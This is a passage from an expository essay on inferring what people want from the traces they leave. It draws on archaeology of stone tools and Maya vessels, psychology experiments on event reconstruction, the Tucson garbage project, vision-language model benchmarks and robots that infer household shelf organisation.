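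The final choice was also haphazard, because when it was time to attach the handles, Morton and Dempsey took some flakes from the top of the pile in a box instead of comparing all 35 again. The finished knives therefore depended partly on the order in which the flakes went into the box. RLSP, the algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences from her room, assumes that a person compares the available options and usually picks a better one. An observer who assumed this here would treat the flakes at the bottom of the box as rejects, although the men may never have considered them for the final 12. The knives were also a compromise between two people, so their shapes may not match what either man would have chosen alone.

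Two days of work by two men can show that skilled makers select flakes by criteria that a finished shape doesn't reveal, but not how prehistoric people made tools. According to AcaWiki, other observers have seen similar behaviour among living toolmakers. A regular shape isn't conclusive evidence of a plan either, because stone breaks in a limited number of ways and early toolmakers could have produced shapes that look carefully designed without intending to.

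Hiscock proposes reconstructing the physical history of each stone instead of guessing which tool its maker had in mind. In *Looking the other way*, he argues that this lets archaeologists tell cores, tools and retouched flakes apart with little ambiguity, though he accepts that it is of limited help with some traditional questions.

### Wear, residues and replicas

*Use-wear analysis* is the study of the marks that use leaves on a tool, such as polish and fine scratches. *Rethinking Use-Wear Analysis and Experimentation* (Marreiros, Calandra and colleagues, 2020) traces its systematic form to the Soviet archaeologist Sergei Semenov, who examined tools under a low-power microscope in the 1950s. Lawrence Keeley and others later used higher magnification to distinguish kinds of wear.

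To learn what a polish indicates, researchers make a copy of the tool, use the copy for a known task, such as scraping hide or cutting wood, and compare the wear with that on the ancient tool. These experiments have shown that different materials tend to leave different patterns. But the patterns also depend on the stone, so researchers need new experiments for each type of stone.

Experiments can also test a measurement. The archaeologist Steven Kuhn wanted to know how much of a stone scraper its owner had worn away by resharpening it. He proposed comparing the thickness of the chipped edge with the thickness of the whole tool. To test this method, he resharpened 25 flakes repeatedly and took the measurement after each round.

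Marreiros and colleagues criticize their own field for describing wear subjectively and lacking common standards, which makes it hard to compare results from different laboratories. Movement in the soil can also mark a stone long after its last use. Researchers used to examine mostly retouched tools, assuming these were the important ones. When they looked at unretouched flakes, they found wear on those too, as one might expect after watching Morton and Dempsey.

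Residue analysis can identify what a tool or pot touched, while use-wear gives evidence of how the tool moved and how hard the material was. Even together, they may not show what an object was for. For example, archaeologists find large numbers of *splintered pieces*, which are stones with battered, flaking ends. Some interpret them as wedges for splitting bone or antler, and others as worn-out *cores*, the blocks from which people struck flakes. Both uses could leave similar damage, an example of equifinality. *On bipolar reduction and splintered pieces* concludes from experiments, excavations and observations of living toolmakers that most, though not all, are cores.

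*Use-Trace Epistemology and the Logic of Inference* (2016) explains why such conclusions remain uncertain even though physical laws govern how stone wears. Experiments with a replica can show that scraping hide can produce a certain polish. But to conclude that an ancient tool with this polish was used to scrape hide, the archaeologist must judge that no other activity is a more likely explanation, and the true explanation may be an activity nobody has tested.

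### Learning from living people

Many ideas about what an object was for come from *ethnographic analogy*, in which archaeologists interpret the remains of past societies by comparing them with living or recently recorded ones. The method has long been controversial. Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction against Analogy*, describes how reports of other peoples from the sixteenth century onwards helped European scholars recognise ancient tools as tools. Before that, people had thought some of them had a mythical or magical origin.

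The same method later led to some of archaeology's worst mistakes. In lectures he first gave in 1906, William Sollas matched prehistoric peoples in Europe with living hunters, such as the Inuit and the San of southern Africa. He believed that stronger races had driven the ancestors of these hunters to the edges of the world, where they had stopped developing. He treated this theory as fact, so he assumed the similarity he was supposed to demonstrate.

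After such excesses, many archaeologists avoided interpretation and collected facts. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn complained about this in 1940 and warned that archaeologists might end up like an Aldous Huxley character who spent his life writing the history of the three-pronged fork. Later critics rejected analogy. Richard Gould called it "an idea whose time is gone", because archaeologists who interpret the past by analogy with the present may overlook ways of life that no longer exist.

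Wylie replies that the critics' alternative methods are analogies too. This seems true of the methods in this section. Someone who compares the wear on an ancient scraper with the wear on a replica assumes that stone behaved then as it does now. Wylie also argues that analogies can be wrong without all being misleading, and that archaeologists can use them responsibly if they accept certain constraints.

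Sollas's mistake shows that an analogy requires a reason to think the known similarities are connected to the one being inferred. Physics provides such a reason for stone wear, since the same pressure on the same stone should have the same effect in any century. The link between a cup-like shape and drinking is weaker, because people also make cups as trophies and souvenirs, but inferring use from shape can still give the right answer. Archaeologists called certain spouted Maya pots "chocolate pots" before there was any chemical evidence, and Science News reports that at least some of them did contain cacao.

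An analogy also needs less support if it is only a counterexample. Hiscock needed only one reliable observation of living toolmakers to show that people sometimes pass over retouched flakes. Sollas used living hunters to describe how particular prehistoric people had lived, which would have required evidence that the two groups were alike in the relevant ways.

### Hawkes's ladder

In 1954 the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked how hard it is to infer different aspects of past life from remains without written texts. He thought it was relatively easy to infer how people made things, fairly easy to infer how they got their food, considerably harder to infer their social and political institutions, and hardest of all to infer their religious beliefs. Archaeologists call this ranking Hawkes's ladder.

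The ladder makes sense because physical laws limit the possible answers to some questions more than others. Clay hardens only if someone heats it enough, whatever the potter believes, so a hard pot is good evidence of a hot fire but is compatible with almost any religion. Preferences don't all belong at one level of the ladder. We can easily infer from a worn knife that someone wanted a sharp edge, but why people wanted cacao in a painted vase depends on customs and beliefs, which are near the top.

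Lewis Binford, an American archaeologist who led a movement in the 1960s to make the field more scientific, objected that the ladder reflects the limits of archaeologists' methods rather than of the evidence. People use objects in their social and religious lives as well as in practical tasks, so the objects should carry evidence of all of these. With better theories about how customs affect what people leave behind, archaeologists could infer more about the upper rungs. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who treats the ladder as a permanent barrier, but the upper rungs may still be harder to reach than the lower ones.

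Another objection is that the rungs are not separate. Morton and Dempsey often disagreed about which flakes were suitable, so an explanation of the knives' shapes would have to include the two men's relationship. Kluckhohn similarly argued that archaeologists need theory even to identify something as archaeological evidence, so even the bottom rung requires interpretation.

The Maya vessels almost reverse Hawkes's order of difficulty. The flask's inscription is direct evidence of an idea about tobacco, but archaeologists still haven't settled what the labelled vases contained, which should be an easy question. Hawkes could reply that he was discussing objects without texts. But the vases show that a text can make an easy question harder if archaeologists trust it too soon.

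### What happens before anyone digs

From the 1970s, the American archaeologist Michael Schiffer argued that archaeologists have to work out how remains came to be where they are before interpreting them. People throw things away, move rubbish, reuse old objects and take valuables with them when they leave. Afterwards, roots, animals, water and decay change what is left. Schiffer separated these human and natural effects, and warned against treating the result as a direct picture of past life.

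To infer a family's preferences from the pots found in its house, an observer needs to know how the family left, because people with time to pack choose what to leave behind. A family that moves out at its own pace takes the good pots and leaves the broken ones. An observer who assumed that people keep what they like close to them would then conclude that the family liked broken pots. If the house burned down suddenly, the good pots might still be on the shelf.

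Ford and colleagues took 44 of their 54 pieces of pottery from construction layers and ten from rubbish heaps. Builders may have brought in broken pottery from elsewhere as filling, so cacao on a piece from inside a small house is weaker evidence that its occupants drank cacao than it seems. Many of the labelled vases come from burials, which protect pottery well, but mourners may not have chosen vases that the dead person used every day.

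Reuse can also hide an earlier purpose. *Exaptive Tool Use* describes a stone axe with battering from later use as a hammer, and points out that people with quite different intentions can leave the same marks on a tool. The laced Maya vases may be a similar case, if people first drank from them and then stored beans in them after they cracked. Decay also biases the record, because stone survives better than wood, cloth or food. Archaeologists may know a toolmaker only from her stone flakes, even if she spent most of the day weaving baskets.

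Marreiros and colleagues note that the wear a stone tool acquires in the ground can help researchers work out how a site formed. An archaeologist who recognises that wear can also discount it when judging how someone used the tool.

### Errors that have nothing to do with each other

Since every method here can fail, archaeologists combine several. This helps most if the methods would fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scratches inside a vase are five times as probable if it held dry goods as if it held drinks, and that a lack of residue is four times as probable. If the two are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 4, or 20. But a museum worker who scrubbed the vase with a stiff brush could have both scratched it and removed the residue. The more plausible this explanation is, the further the true ratio falls below 20.

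The shape and the label of a chocolate vase are not fully independent evidence of its use, because scholars worked out some of the Maya words for types of vessel partly by noticing which words appeared on which shapes of pot. If a cup-like vase has a word on it translated as "drinking vessel", the shape may already have influenced that translation. The nicotine in the tobacco flask, however, is evidence that doesn't depend on how scholars read the flask's inscription.

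Experiments can share errors as well. The British archaeologist Martin Bell complains that people who reconstruct prehistoric roundhouses often copy an earlier reconstruction instead of starting from the remains at a particular site, a practice he calls "Xeroxing". If the earlier reconstruction has the wrong roof, the copies will too, so ten of them provide hardly more evidence than one.

Evidence from unrelated methods can sometimes narrow down a purpose that none of them could detect alone. Loughmiller-Cardinal and Cardinal return to their example of office mugs. A mug can hold almost anything small, but suppose chemical tests on many mugs find only coffee and ink. The mugs' physical properties can't explain such a narrow range of uses, so the reason probably lies in what their owners wanted them for. The chemists would have to test for more than coffee and ink, or the narrow range might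 only reflect what they had looked for.

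## Cookie crumbs and bedrooms: how well people read one another's traces

People interpret traces all the time without an archaeologist's training. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) describes an empty reception desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a mobile phone on it. A visitor might guess that the receptionist is restless, has little to do and will be back soon, since people rarely leave a phone behind for long.

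The visitor could be wrong about all of this. A colleague may have chewed the pencil, and the receptionist may have rushed out because of a fire. Psychologists have studied such guesses in simplified rooms, where they can calculate what the evidence supports, and in real offices and bedrooms, where they can compare a guess with what the occupant is actually like.

### A pile of crumbs

The simplified rooms are 7-by-7 grids with a possible goal in each of three corners, up to three doors, and sometimes a few walls. Someone has walked from a door to one of the goals and dropped a pile of cookie crumbs on the way. The observer has to work out which door the person used and which goal they wanted.

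Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose that people do this by *event reconstruction*, imagining the actions that could have left the trace and then asking which goals would explain those actions. The researchers' model needs one part for how goals produce paths and another for how paths leave crumbs.

In the first part, each step costs the visitor 1 point and reaching a goal earns up to 100. The simulated visitor therefore almost always takes a shortest route, and chooses evenly among routes that are equally short. In the second part, the visitor drops exactly one pile and is equally likely to drop it on any square of the path. The probability of finding crumbs on a particular square is then 1 divided by the length of the path if the path crosses that square, and zero if it doesn't. Together these give

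P(d, g | s) ∝ P(d, g) × Σ P(s | t) × P(t | d, g), summed over every path *t*

Here *d* is the door, *g* is the goal, *s* is the room as the observer finds it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". RLSP, the robot algorithm tested in Alice's room, adds up the probabilities of possible pasts in much the same way.

One of the rooms has a door at the top and another at the bottom. The crumbs show that the visitor came in at the top and wasn't heading for corner B, but the visitor could have been going to either A or C. An example with invented figures shows how the model could reach this answer. The walk from the top door to A covers 6 squares and crosses the crumbs half the time, while the walk to C covers 10 squares and always crosses them. No sensible route to B crosses them, and neither does any route from the bottom door. Dividing the chance of crossing the crumbs by the length of the walk gives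 a score of 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083, for A and 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, for C. If all the doors and goals were equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are 45% for A and 55% for C. C is only slightly more likely, even though the visitor was twice as likely to cross the crumbs on the way there, because the longer walk offered more places to drop them.

In another room, an observer can tell from the crumbs that the visitor wanted C, but not which door they used. This kind of equifinality is harmless, at least for an observer who only cares about goals.

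### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 40 people in the United States judged 23 of these rooms online. They rated each corner on a slider from "definitely no" to "definitely", and each door if there was more than one. The researchers designed some rooms to leave no doubt, some to rule out one answer, and some to leave every answer possible. They also made sure that simple rules, such as choosing the corner nearest the crumbs, would often fail.

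People's average judgements had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's predictions overall, 0.95 for goals and 0.92 for doors. Their judgements were uncertain for the same rooms as the model's predictions, and to a similar degree. A rival statistical model that used only the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, corners and doors reached a correlation of 0.49, even though the researchers had trained it on people's answers. They had fixed the settings of the event-reconstruction model before collecting any data.

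The correlation measures how closely people's confidence matched what the crumbs would justify if the model's assumptions were true. It does not measure how often people were right, because nobody had actually walked through the rooms. It also uses the average judgments of 40 people, whose individual errors partly cancel out, so a single observer would probably match the model less closely.

In the second experiment, another 40 people saw the same rooms and drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. On average, the model assigned these paths about 17,000 times the probability assigned by a baseline that wandered at random without turning straight back. This baseline was easy to beat, since a fairly direct route to a corner looks very unlike a random walk. People drew inefficient paths more often than the model did.

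Comparing the two experiments gives better support for event reconstruction. Lopez-Brau and colleagues calculated the proportion of drawn paths that started at each door and ended at each corner. These proportions correlated at 0.89 with the slider judgements of the first group, who had drawn nothing. They conclude that each person drew a path at random from the ones they considered plausible, in proportion to its probability. However, the group would also produce similar proportions if each person had a firm favourite and the favourites differed.

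In the third experiment, 40 people saw 15 rooms, each with two piles of crumbs, and judged whether one or two visitors had been there. The event-reconstruction model compares single paths that cross both piles with pairs of paths that account for one pile each. Its correlation with people's judgements was lower, at 0.76, and with so few rooms the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91. A model based on distances reached only 0.19. People differed most from the event-reconstruction model in rooms where one answer was probable but not certain. Telling visitors apart matters in shared homes, where an observer has to decide who left which traces before inferring what anyone wants.

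### Ten samples instead of 300,000

Lopez-Brau and colleagues estimated the sum over paths by simulating more than 300,000 walks for each goal and discarding those that missed the crumbs. People probably don't imagine that many walks before answering. Chandra and colleagues got comparable estimates in the same kind of room from 10 samples per goal, using an algorithm that borrows from graphics programs. They study *snapshot inference*, inferring a person's goal from a single view of a scene. In their version of the room, instead of crumbs, the observer sees the person partway through the walk, but the calculation is nearly the same.

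The algorithm saves computation mostly by never simulating a path that misses the observed square. It starts at that square and simulates a sensible walk to the goal. Separately, it samples the earlier part of the path by stepping backwards, favouring squares from which a person with that goal would probably have moved to the current one. It then adjusts the weight of each path to correct the bias this introduces.

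The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop going back. At each step, it decides at random whether to end the path. If the chance of continuing is nine in ten, each path that continues is given 10/9 as much weight, so that long pasts keep their proper share of the total. Even so, a backward path may never reach a place where the person could have started. If an observer knows that a driver set out from a red house somewhere in the city, few backward paths will happen to end at one. The algorithm can therefore simulate some journeys forwards from red houses and look for points where a backward path meets one of them.

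Comparing the 10 samples one team used with the other's 300,000 exaggerates the improvement for simple rooms, because the first team may have used many more than it needed. Chandra and colleagues also tested both methods with 10 samples, and scored the error from 0 (a perfect match with the correct probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). In a room with two doors, the average error was 0.026 for the new method and 0.063 for the old one. The difference was greater for the table of letter blocks left in the middle of spelling a word, where the errors were 0.358 and 0.985. The old method sometimes failed to produce one usable sample of that scene in 1,000 attempts. The new method's error there is still large, so 10 samples are enough for a small room but not for every scene.

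A person might be able to imagine ten paths in a few seconds. That makes the algorithm a more plausible account of human thinking, but it doesn't show that people work backwards this way. Chandra and colleagues suggest tracking people's eye movements to find out.

### What the participants already knew

The researchers gave participants a lot of help. They marked the three possible goals on the floor plan, and told participants that the visitor had gone directly to one of them and was equally likely to have used any door. In the first two experiments there was always just one visitor. The researchers wrote the instructions to rule out visitors who wander about or want two things at once. Anyone who failed a test on the instructions twice could not take part.

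In a real kitchen, people have no such instructions. Crumbs under the table could have come from anyone in the family on any day since someone last swept, and the observer has no list of three things that person might have wanted. People may still read these traces well because they know a lot about kitchens, but these experiments can't show that.

The model also assumes that the visitor knew the room perfectly, so it can't represent somebody who crossed the floor to look for something. People can sometimes allow for missing knowledge. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) describes research in which children looked at pictures of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. The children inferred from the drawers whether somebody had been searching or just playing, and how sure that person had been of where to look. These inferences partly separate what the person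 wanted from what they believed, which RLSP could not do.

### Noticing that somebody was there

Participants in the crumb experiments also knew that someone had been in the room. Outside a laboratory, people have to notice this for themselves. Lopez-Brau and colleagues think it would take too much effort to search every scene for signs of other people, so certain features probably trigger the search.

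Order is one such feature. Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) report in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* that people recognise early in life that agents can make things more orderly, while inanimate objects usually make them less so. Infants about a year old already expect neat stacks of blocks to be the work of an agent. Evenly rounded holes helped archaeologists identify a vulture's wing bone, found in a German cave in 2008, as a flute about 40,000 years old. A replica played recognisable notes.

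Small mistakes are another clue. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people are faster and more accurate at finding block towers with slight, human-looking errors than perfectly aligned ones. People are also more likely to think a machine made an object if it looks too perfect.

In *Entropy, order and agency*, Schachner and Kim (2018) tested whether people simply associate order with agents. If so, people would see an agent behind every orderly pattern, even one with an obvious natural cause. The study used an animated staircase whose steps play notes like a xylophone. Sixty participants heard five notes while a curtain hid the staircase, then judged whether a ball had rolled down the stairs or a cartoon character called Fred had been on them.

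On one staircase, the steps were in order of pitch, so a ball rolling down would play a descending scale. On the other, the steps were out of order, so the ball would play a jumble of notes. The table gives the average answers, from −2 for "definitely the ball" to +2 for "definitely Fred".

| Notes heard | Steps in order of pitch | Steps out of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
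| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People attributed a descending scale to the ball on the staircase with steps in order, but to Fred on the other staircase. They stopped treating order as a sign of an agent when gravity could explain it, and they were willing to credit Fred with a jumble if a ball could not have produced it. Order had no further effect. On the staircase with steps in order, where a ball could produce neither the ascending scale nor the jumble, people were no more confident that Fred had played the scale than the jumble.

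Participants had only two causes to choose from, and they had just watched a demonstration of how each staircase worked. Schachner and Kim excluded 24 other people for not remembering which steps played the highest and lowest notes. People who don't know of a natural cause can't use it to explain the order they see. Schachner and Kim suggest that this is why people who do not fully understand natural selection may see a designer in nature. The visitor who took a fallen stone for a sundial made a similar mistake, because he saw no sign of the collapsed room that would have explained the stone.

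Knowing about animals and objects may not be enough to connect them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues note that the monkeys do not infer a python from its tracks, or a leopard from a dead gazelle in a tree. They fail even after seeing the predator and the evidence together.

### Copied designs and limited choices

A feature of an object is weaker evidence of what its owner wants if the owner copied the whole design from somebody else. People seem to be good at spotting such copying. Two papers examined whether they just look for similarity or think about how each object came to be (Schachner, Brady and colleagues, *Intuitive archeology*, 2018; Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner, *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, 2019). Jara-Ettinger and Schachner conclude from this research that a model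 that accounts for whether two makers would have arrived at the same design independently predicts people's judgements better than similarity alone.

Suppose two children build toy train tracks with the same bend. If the bend is the efficient way around an obstacle, both children might have thought of it. If nothing is in the way, the bend wastes track, and it would be a strange coincidence for both to choose it independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a copied track has a 90% chance of sharing the bend. If 60% of children would build the bend anyway to get around an obstacle, a match has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of copying. If only 2% would build a pointless bend, the ratio is 45.

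Children reason in a similar way. Pesowski, Quy and colleagues (2020), in *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, found that 52 children aged 7 to 9 were less likely to infer copying from two identical track designs if the designs were efficient. If two children's tracks share a pointless bend, an algorithm that treated the bend as the second child's own choice would conclude that the child likes bends. It would be safer to conclude that the child wanted a track like the first one.

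People also consider what else the owner could have chosen. In experiments reported in *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects* (Hurwitz and Schachner, 2020), a stranger had picked one object from each of two sets, and participants decided which choice they would rather see in order to learn about the stranger. They preferred to see choices from larger sets, from sets that varied in style rather than only in colour, and from sets in which every object worked. Picking the only working lamp out of four reveals little about a person's taste in lamps, just as putting a bed under the window reveals little about their preferences if it fits nowhere else. People apparently apply this principle without instruction.

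### Offices and bedrooms

Real rooms contain hundreds of objects, and psychologists can compare an observer's impression with the actual occupant. In the two studies reported in *A room with a cue* (Gosling, Ko and colleagues, 2002), observers rated people's personalities from their offices or bedrooms alone. Independent observers tended to form similar impressions of the same person, though agreement varied slightly by trait and between offices and bedrooms.

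Observers can agree with one another and still be wrong. If most people believe that those who keep houseplants are kind, they will agree that the owner of a windowsill full of plants is kind, whether or not she is. The observers' ratings need an independent check. Gosling and colleagues compared them with ratings by the occupants and by people who knew the occupants, which is a reasonable but imperfect check. Occupants may flatter themselves, and a friend has probably seen the bedroom too, so the friend and the observer may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the plants.

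Rooms are also difficult for event reconstruction, as a general account, to explain. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that people call the owner of a messy room disorganised without appearing to imagine any particular action that made the mess. People may have learned to associate mess directly with disorganisation. Such associations are quick but could fail when the mess has an unusual cause, such as a burglary or a visiting toddler.

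A personality trait would also be of limited use to a household robot. From someone's tidiness, the robot could infer that she is more likely to want the books straightened, but not whether she wants them ordered by height or subject.

People display some objects in homes and offices to show others who they are, and they buy luxury goods partly to send a message. They leave other traces just by doing things, with no audience in mind. A guitar on the wall might be a display, while a worn patch on its neck comes from playing. If the guitar is spotless, its owner may care more about being seen as a musician than about playing. In that case, a robot that booked her guitar lessons would have misunderstood her preference.

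The leftovers of an activity are harder to fake because someone has to do the activity to produce them. But they are easy to remove, and an occupant who expects visitors may clear away the pizza boxes and leave the philosophy books.

Displays can also be direct messages. A jacket on a chair keeps the seat without physically blocking it, because other people infer that someone put it there on purpose. Objects can keep people off a path in the same way. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner suggest that people work out the meaning of such an object once and then remember it, so they don't need to reason about each new jacket. For an observer who gets the meaning right, these objects are among the clearest traces of what someone wants, because the owner meant them to be understood.

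### What people said and what they threw away

Researchers can check what people consume more easily than what they are like. From the early 1970s, the archaeologist William Rathje ran a project in which students and researchers sorted and recorded household rubbish in Tucson, Arizona. *From Tikal to Tucson*, a 1981 profile of Rathje, explains that some of the rubbish came from districts where social scientists had already interviewed residents. Residents of the three districts with the lowest reported beer drinking threw away the most beer cans per household.

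This result is striking but hard to interpret, because it compares districts, not individual households. The residents who gave interviews may not be the ones who threw away the cans. Both measurements could be correct. Suppose 20% of households in one district drink beer and throw away 20 cans a week each, while 60% in another drink it and throw away 5 each. The first district has a smaller share of beer-drinking households but more cans per household, 4 against 3. People who drink from bottles, go to bars or sell their cans to a recycler would also leave fewer cans in the bin.

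Johnstone (1986), in *Alternative Approaches to Nutritional Assessment for Studies of Diet and Disease*, made a better comparison by collecting both kinds of evidence from the same people. Members of 44 one- or two-person households in an Arizona retirement community filled in a questionnaire about their usual diet. For the next six weeks, researchers recorded everything the households threw away.

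On average, the two estimates of total food consumption differed by less than 1%. Their correlation across households was 0.72, so the questionnaire was better at estimating the average than a particular household's consumption. When Johnstone divided people into thirds by how much they consumed, 57% fell in the same third by both methods, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

The estimates differed significantly for 19 of 73 foods. Most of these were foods that people associate with good or bad health, or minor additions to a meal. Johnstone suggests that people adjust their answers about some foods to make a better impression. People may forget the minor additions. Estimates from rubbish also contain errors, since they leave out restaurant meals and include whatever guests ate, but there is no reason to expect these errors to affect healthy foods in particular.

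The project found something similar for recycling. McGuire (1984), in *Recycling*, interviewed 73 households and examined how they disposed of newspapers and aluminium cans. Richer households said they recycled more, but their rubbish contained much the same pattern of recyclable material as everyone else's. *Garbage project on recycling behavior*, which reports on research in Tucson and also used local recyclers' purchase records, likewise found no difference between richer and poorer districts.

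These studies show that traces can correct what people say about their behaviour, especially when one answer sounds better than another, but they don't show that the bin is a better guide than self-report to what people want. Someone who eats biscuits every night and reports eating few may be hiding a preference for biscuits, or may be describing the diet they are trying to keep. The donut box raised the same problem. A robot that restocked the cupboard based on what was in the bin would support the habit, when the owner might have preferred help with the diet. Rathje wanted to use rubbish alongside interviews, not in place of them, to find out why the two disagree.

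People can also misjudge traces by noticing only the memorable ones. In 1988 a *New York Times* article named fast-food packaging as a main cause of the strain on rubbish disposal. Rathje's team measured the rubbish and found that fast-food packaging made up less than a third of 1% of it, and newspapers more than 14%.

### How AI models do with people on video

In *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared people with 27 models that process both images and text, using 8,000 questions about video clips of real events. The questions cover how objects move and change, how a scene looks from somebody else's position, and what people are trying to do. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57% correctly, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, just under 50%. Eleven people who answered every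 question averaged 91%, with scores between 85% and 95%.

The people have a slight advantage in this comparison because they answered while the researchers were still building the test, before the annotators settled on agreed answers. Their scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with one another, though that could hardly account for a gap of 33 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which was also tested, date from 2025, so the results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

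Most of the models could usually recognise the visual details they needed. For 200 of the questions, the researchers added a simpler question about something in the same frames that a model would have to recognise to answer the original. Six of the seven models in this test answered between 70% and 86% of the simpler questions correctly, at least 32 percentage points more than on the originals. The seventh, a much smaller model, did about equally badly on both.

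There is also no clear evidence that intentions were the main difficulty. In a small test with matched pairs of questions about the same videos, three models did about as well on questions about goals as on questions about movement. When the researchers classified 300 errors, the largest group, at 29%, involved mistakes in tracking where things were and when. Another 24% came from using the wrong point of view. For example, models gave the wrong final position for a golf ball relative to the person specified in the question.

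The researchers trained copies of one small model on 1,409 examples, either mostly about intentions or only about movement. Training on intentions raised the score for questions about intentions by 7.3 points, and training on movement raised it by 4.3. The gain from movement training fits the view of Lopez-Brau and colleagues that reading other people takes physical as well as psychological knowledge.

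These videos show people as they act, whereas a robot that arrives in an empty kitchen sees only what they left behind. It is hard to say which is more difficult for a model. A still kitchen removes one of the most common sources of error, which is losing track of movement. But the model would have to reconstruct the actions that a video shows, and notice that the jacket on the chair is there for a reason.

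## Kitchen shelves: robots that infer where a household wants things

When a robot unpacks a new jar of mustard, the food already on the shelves is evidence of where the residents would put it. Tidying is currently the most practical application of inferring goals from surroundings, because the robot only has to choose among perhaps twenty places for one object, and researchers can check its choice against a person's.

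A robot can choose the correct place for an item without having learned anything about the household. Many people keep mustard with other condiments, so a robot relying only on this pattern would often be right. To judge these systems, we need to separate general knowledge about typical homes from inferences about a particular one.

### From film recommendations to shelves

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed the method that film and shopping sites use to recommend products. They asked more than 1,200 people how they would sort toys into boxes or groceries onto shelves. A rating of 1 means that a person wants two objects in the same container, and 0 means that they want them apart. The program predicts the ratings it doesn't have:

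rating = μ + b(pair) + b(person) + s·t

Here μ is the average rating over all people and all pairs of objects. The term b(pair) adjusts for the two objects, since people tend to keep salt with pepper but not candy with vinegar, and b(person) adjusts for someone who groups more or fewer things than average. The last term multiplies a short list of numbers for the pair, s, by another list for the person, t. It is high when the pair suits that person's way of sorting, for example by function rather than by shape.

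Suppose, with invented figures, that μ is 0.4 and the adjustment for tea and mugs is 0.1. For someone with no known habits, the prediction is 0.5, so the robot has no reason to put the tea and mugs together or apart. If someone's other shelves suggest they group things by activity, the last term might add 0.4, and the robot would put the tea with the mugs.

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) extended the idea from shelves to exact positions. They had 75 people arrange dining tables, desks and simple shapes in a simulator. A neural network compressed each person's arrangements into a short list of numbers, then used the list to predict where that person would put each object. Because the list is short, the network has to capture preferences that affect many objects at once, such as those that come from being left-handed.

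Eight people whose data the network had not trained on rated the results for tidiness. The network averaged 8.76 out of 10, but only 3.63 when the researchers replaced the person's list with zeros. That gap overstates the effect of personal preferences, because the version with zeros was a poor guide to what most people like. On the dining table and the desk, a method that learned common arrangements without personalising them scored 7.40, against about 9.0 for the network, so knowing the person added about a point and a half. Copying the person's own arrangement scored 8.51 overall, so a learned preference is mainly useful for objects and rooms the robot hasn't seen the person arrange.

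### How far convention goes

In *Break Out the Silverware*, Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025) tested how well strangers can guess where a household keeps things. People photographed their kitchens with everything put away and marked where they kept items such as bottle openers, plastic containers, painkillers and screwdrivers. This gave 100 questions from 74 kitchens. Each photograph showed about 19 drawers and cupboards on average.

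Three people who had not seen the kitchens before chose the right drawer or cupboard 27%, 36% and 38% of the time, compared with 6% for random choice. Convention and kitchen layout are therefore useful evidence, but the three people were still wrong about two times in three.

The researchers' system, NOAM, turns the photograph into descriptions, such as a tall, narrow cupboard door above the countertop, and asks a language model to choose one. It was right 23% of the time. GPT-4o, working directly from the photograph, was right 8% of the time, but it had to give the coordinates of the right door, whereas NOAM and the people chose from a set of doors and drawers. GPT-4o may therefore have sometimes chosen the right door but given the wrong coordinates. These models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

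The researchers tuned NOAM on a larger set of photographs where nobody knew the true answer, so a stranger's guess counted as correct. NOAM with GPT-4 scored 28% on that set. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the items differed, and they also measure different things. A system could get a perfect score on the larger set by predicting what strangers expect and still open the wrong drawer in most real kitchens.

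### What the rest of the shelf adds

A robot has better evidence of where a household wants things if it can see inside the cupboard. OMAR (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is a system that tries to infer from the shelf alone how it is organised. The robot views the shelf from several angles with a camera on its arm, and a model that processes images and text describes each object's contents, packaging, edibility and orientation. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, infers which of these attributes organise the shelf and ranks places to put a new object. The robot then checks which of those places it can reach without knocking anything over.

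The researchers tested OMAR in simulation on three sets of 100 shelves. On shelves where some objects stood behind others, it scored 63% for "semantic fit". A method that looked only for free space scored 53%, and an earlier language-model system that used a single view scored 34%. The earlier system located only 29% of the objects, while OMAR located 80%, so much of the earlier system's disadvantage came from missing objects rather than from poorer reasoning about the shelf.

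Semantic fit compares the new object with up to three neighbours, giving closer ones more weight:

fit = ¼ × (similar contents + same packaging + same edibility + same orientation)

Each term runs from 0 to 1. If a household keeps its tea beside the mugs, and we assign an invented score of 0.4 for contents, a box of tea there otherwise matches the mugs only in standing upright. Its fit is (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.35. Beside boxes of rice, with the same score for contents, its fit would be (0.4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.85. The robot would therefore score lower for putting the tea where the residents keep it than for putting it beside the rice.

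Kreis and colleagues also had other language models set the score's weights for each shelf, and OMAR again did best, with 58% against 46% and 29%. But a program had filled the shelves at random, with a bias towards putting similar products together, and no resident judged the results. The scores show that OMAR can continue a pattern, which this job requires, but not that it can infer a household's preferences.

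### Seventy-two people, six arrangements each

For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) hired 72 online workers. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in a pictured pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. A system is given five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and has to place the remaining objects where that person put them.

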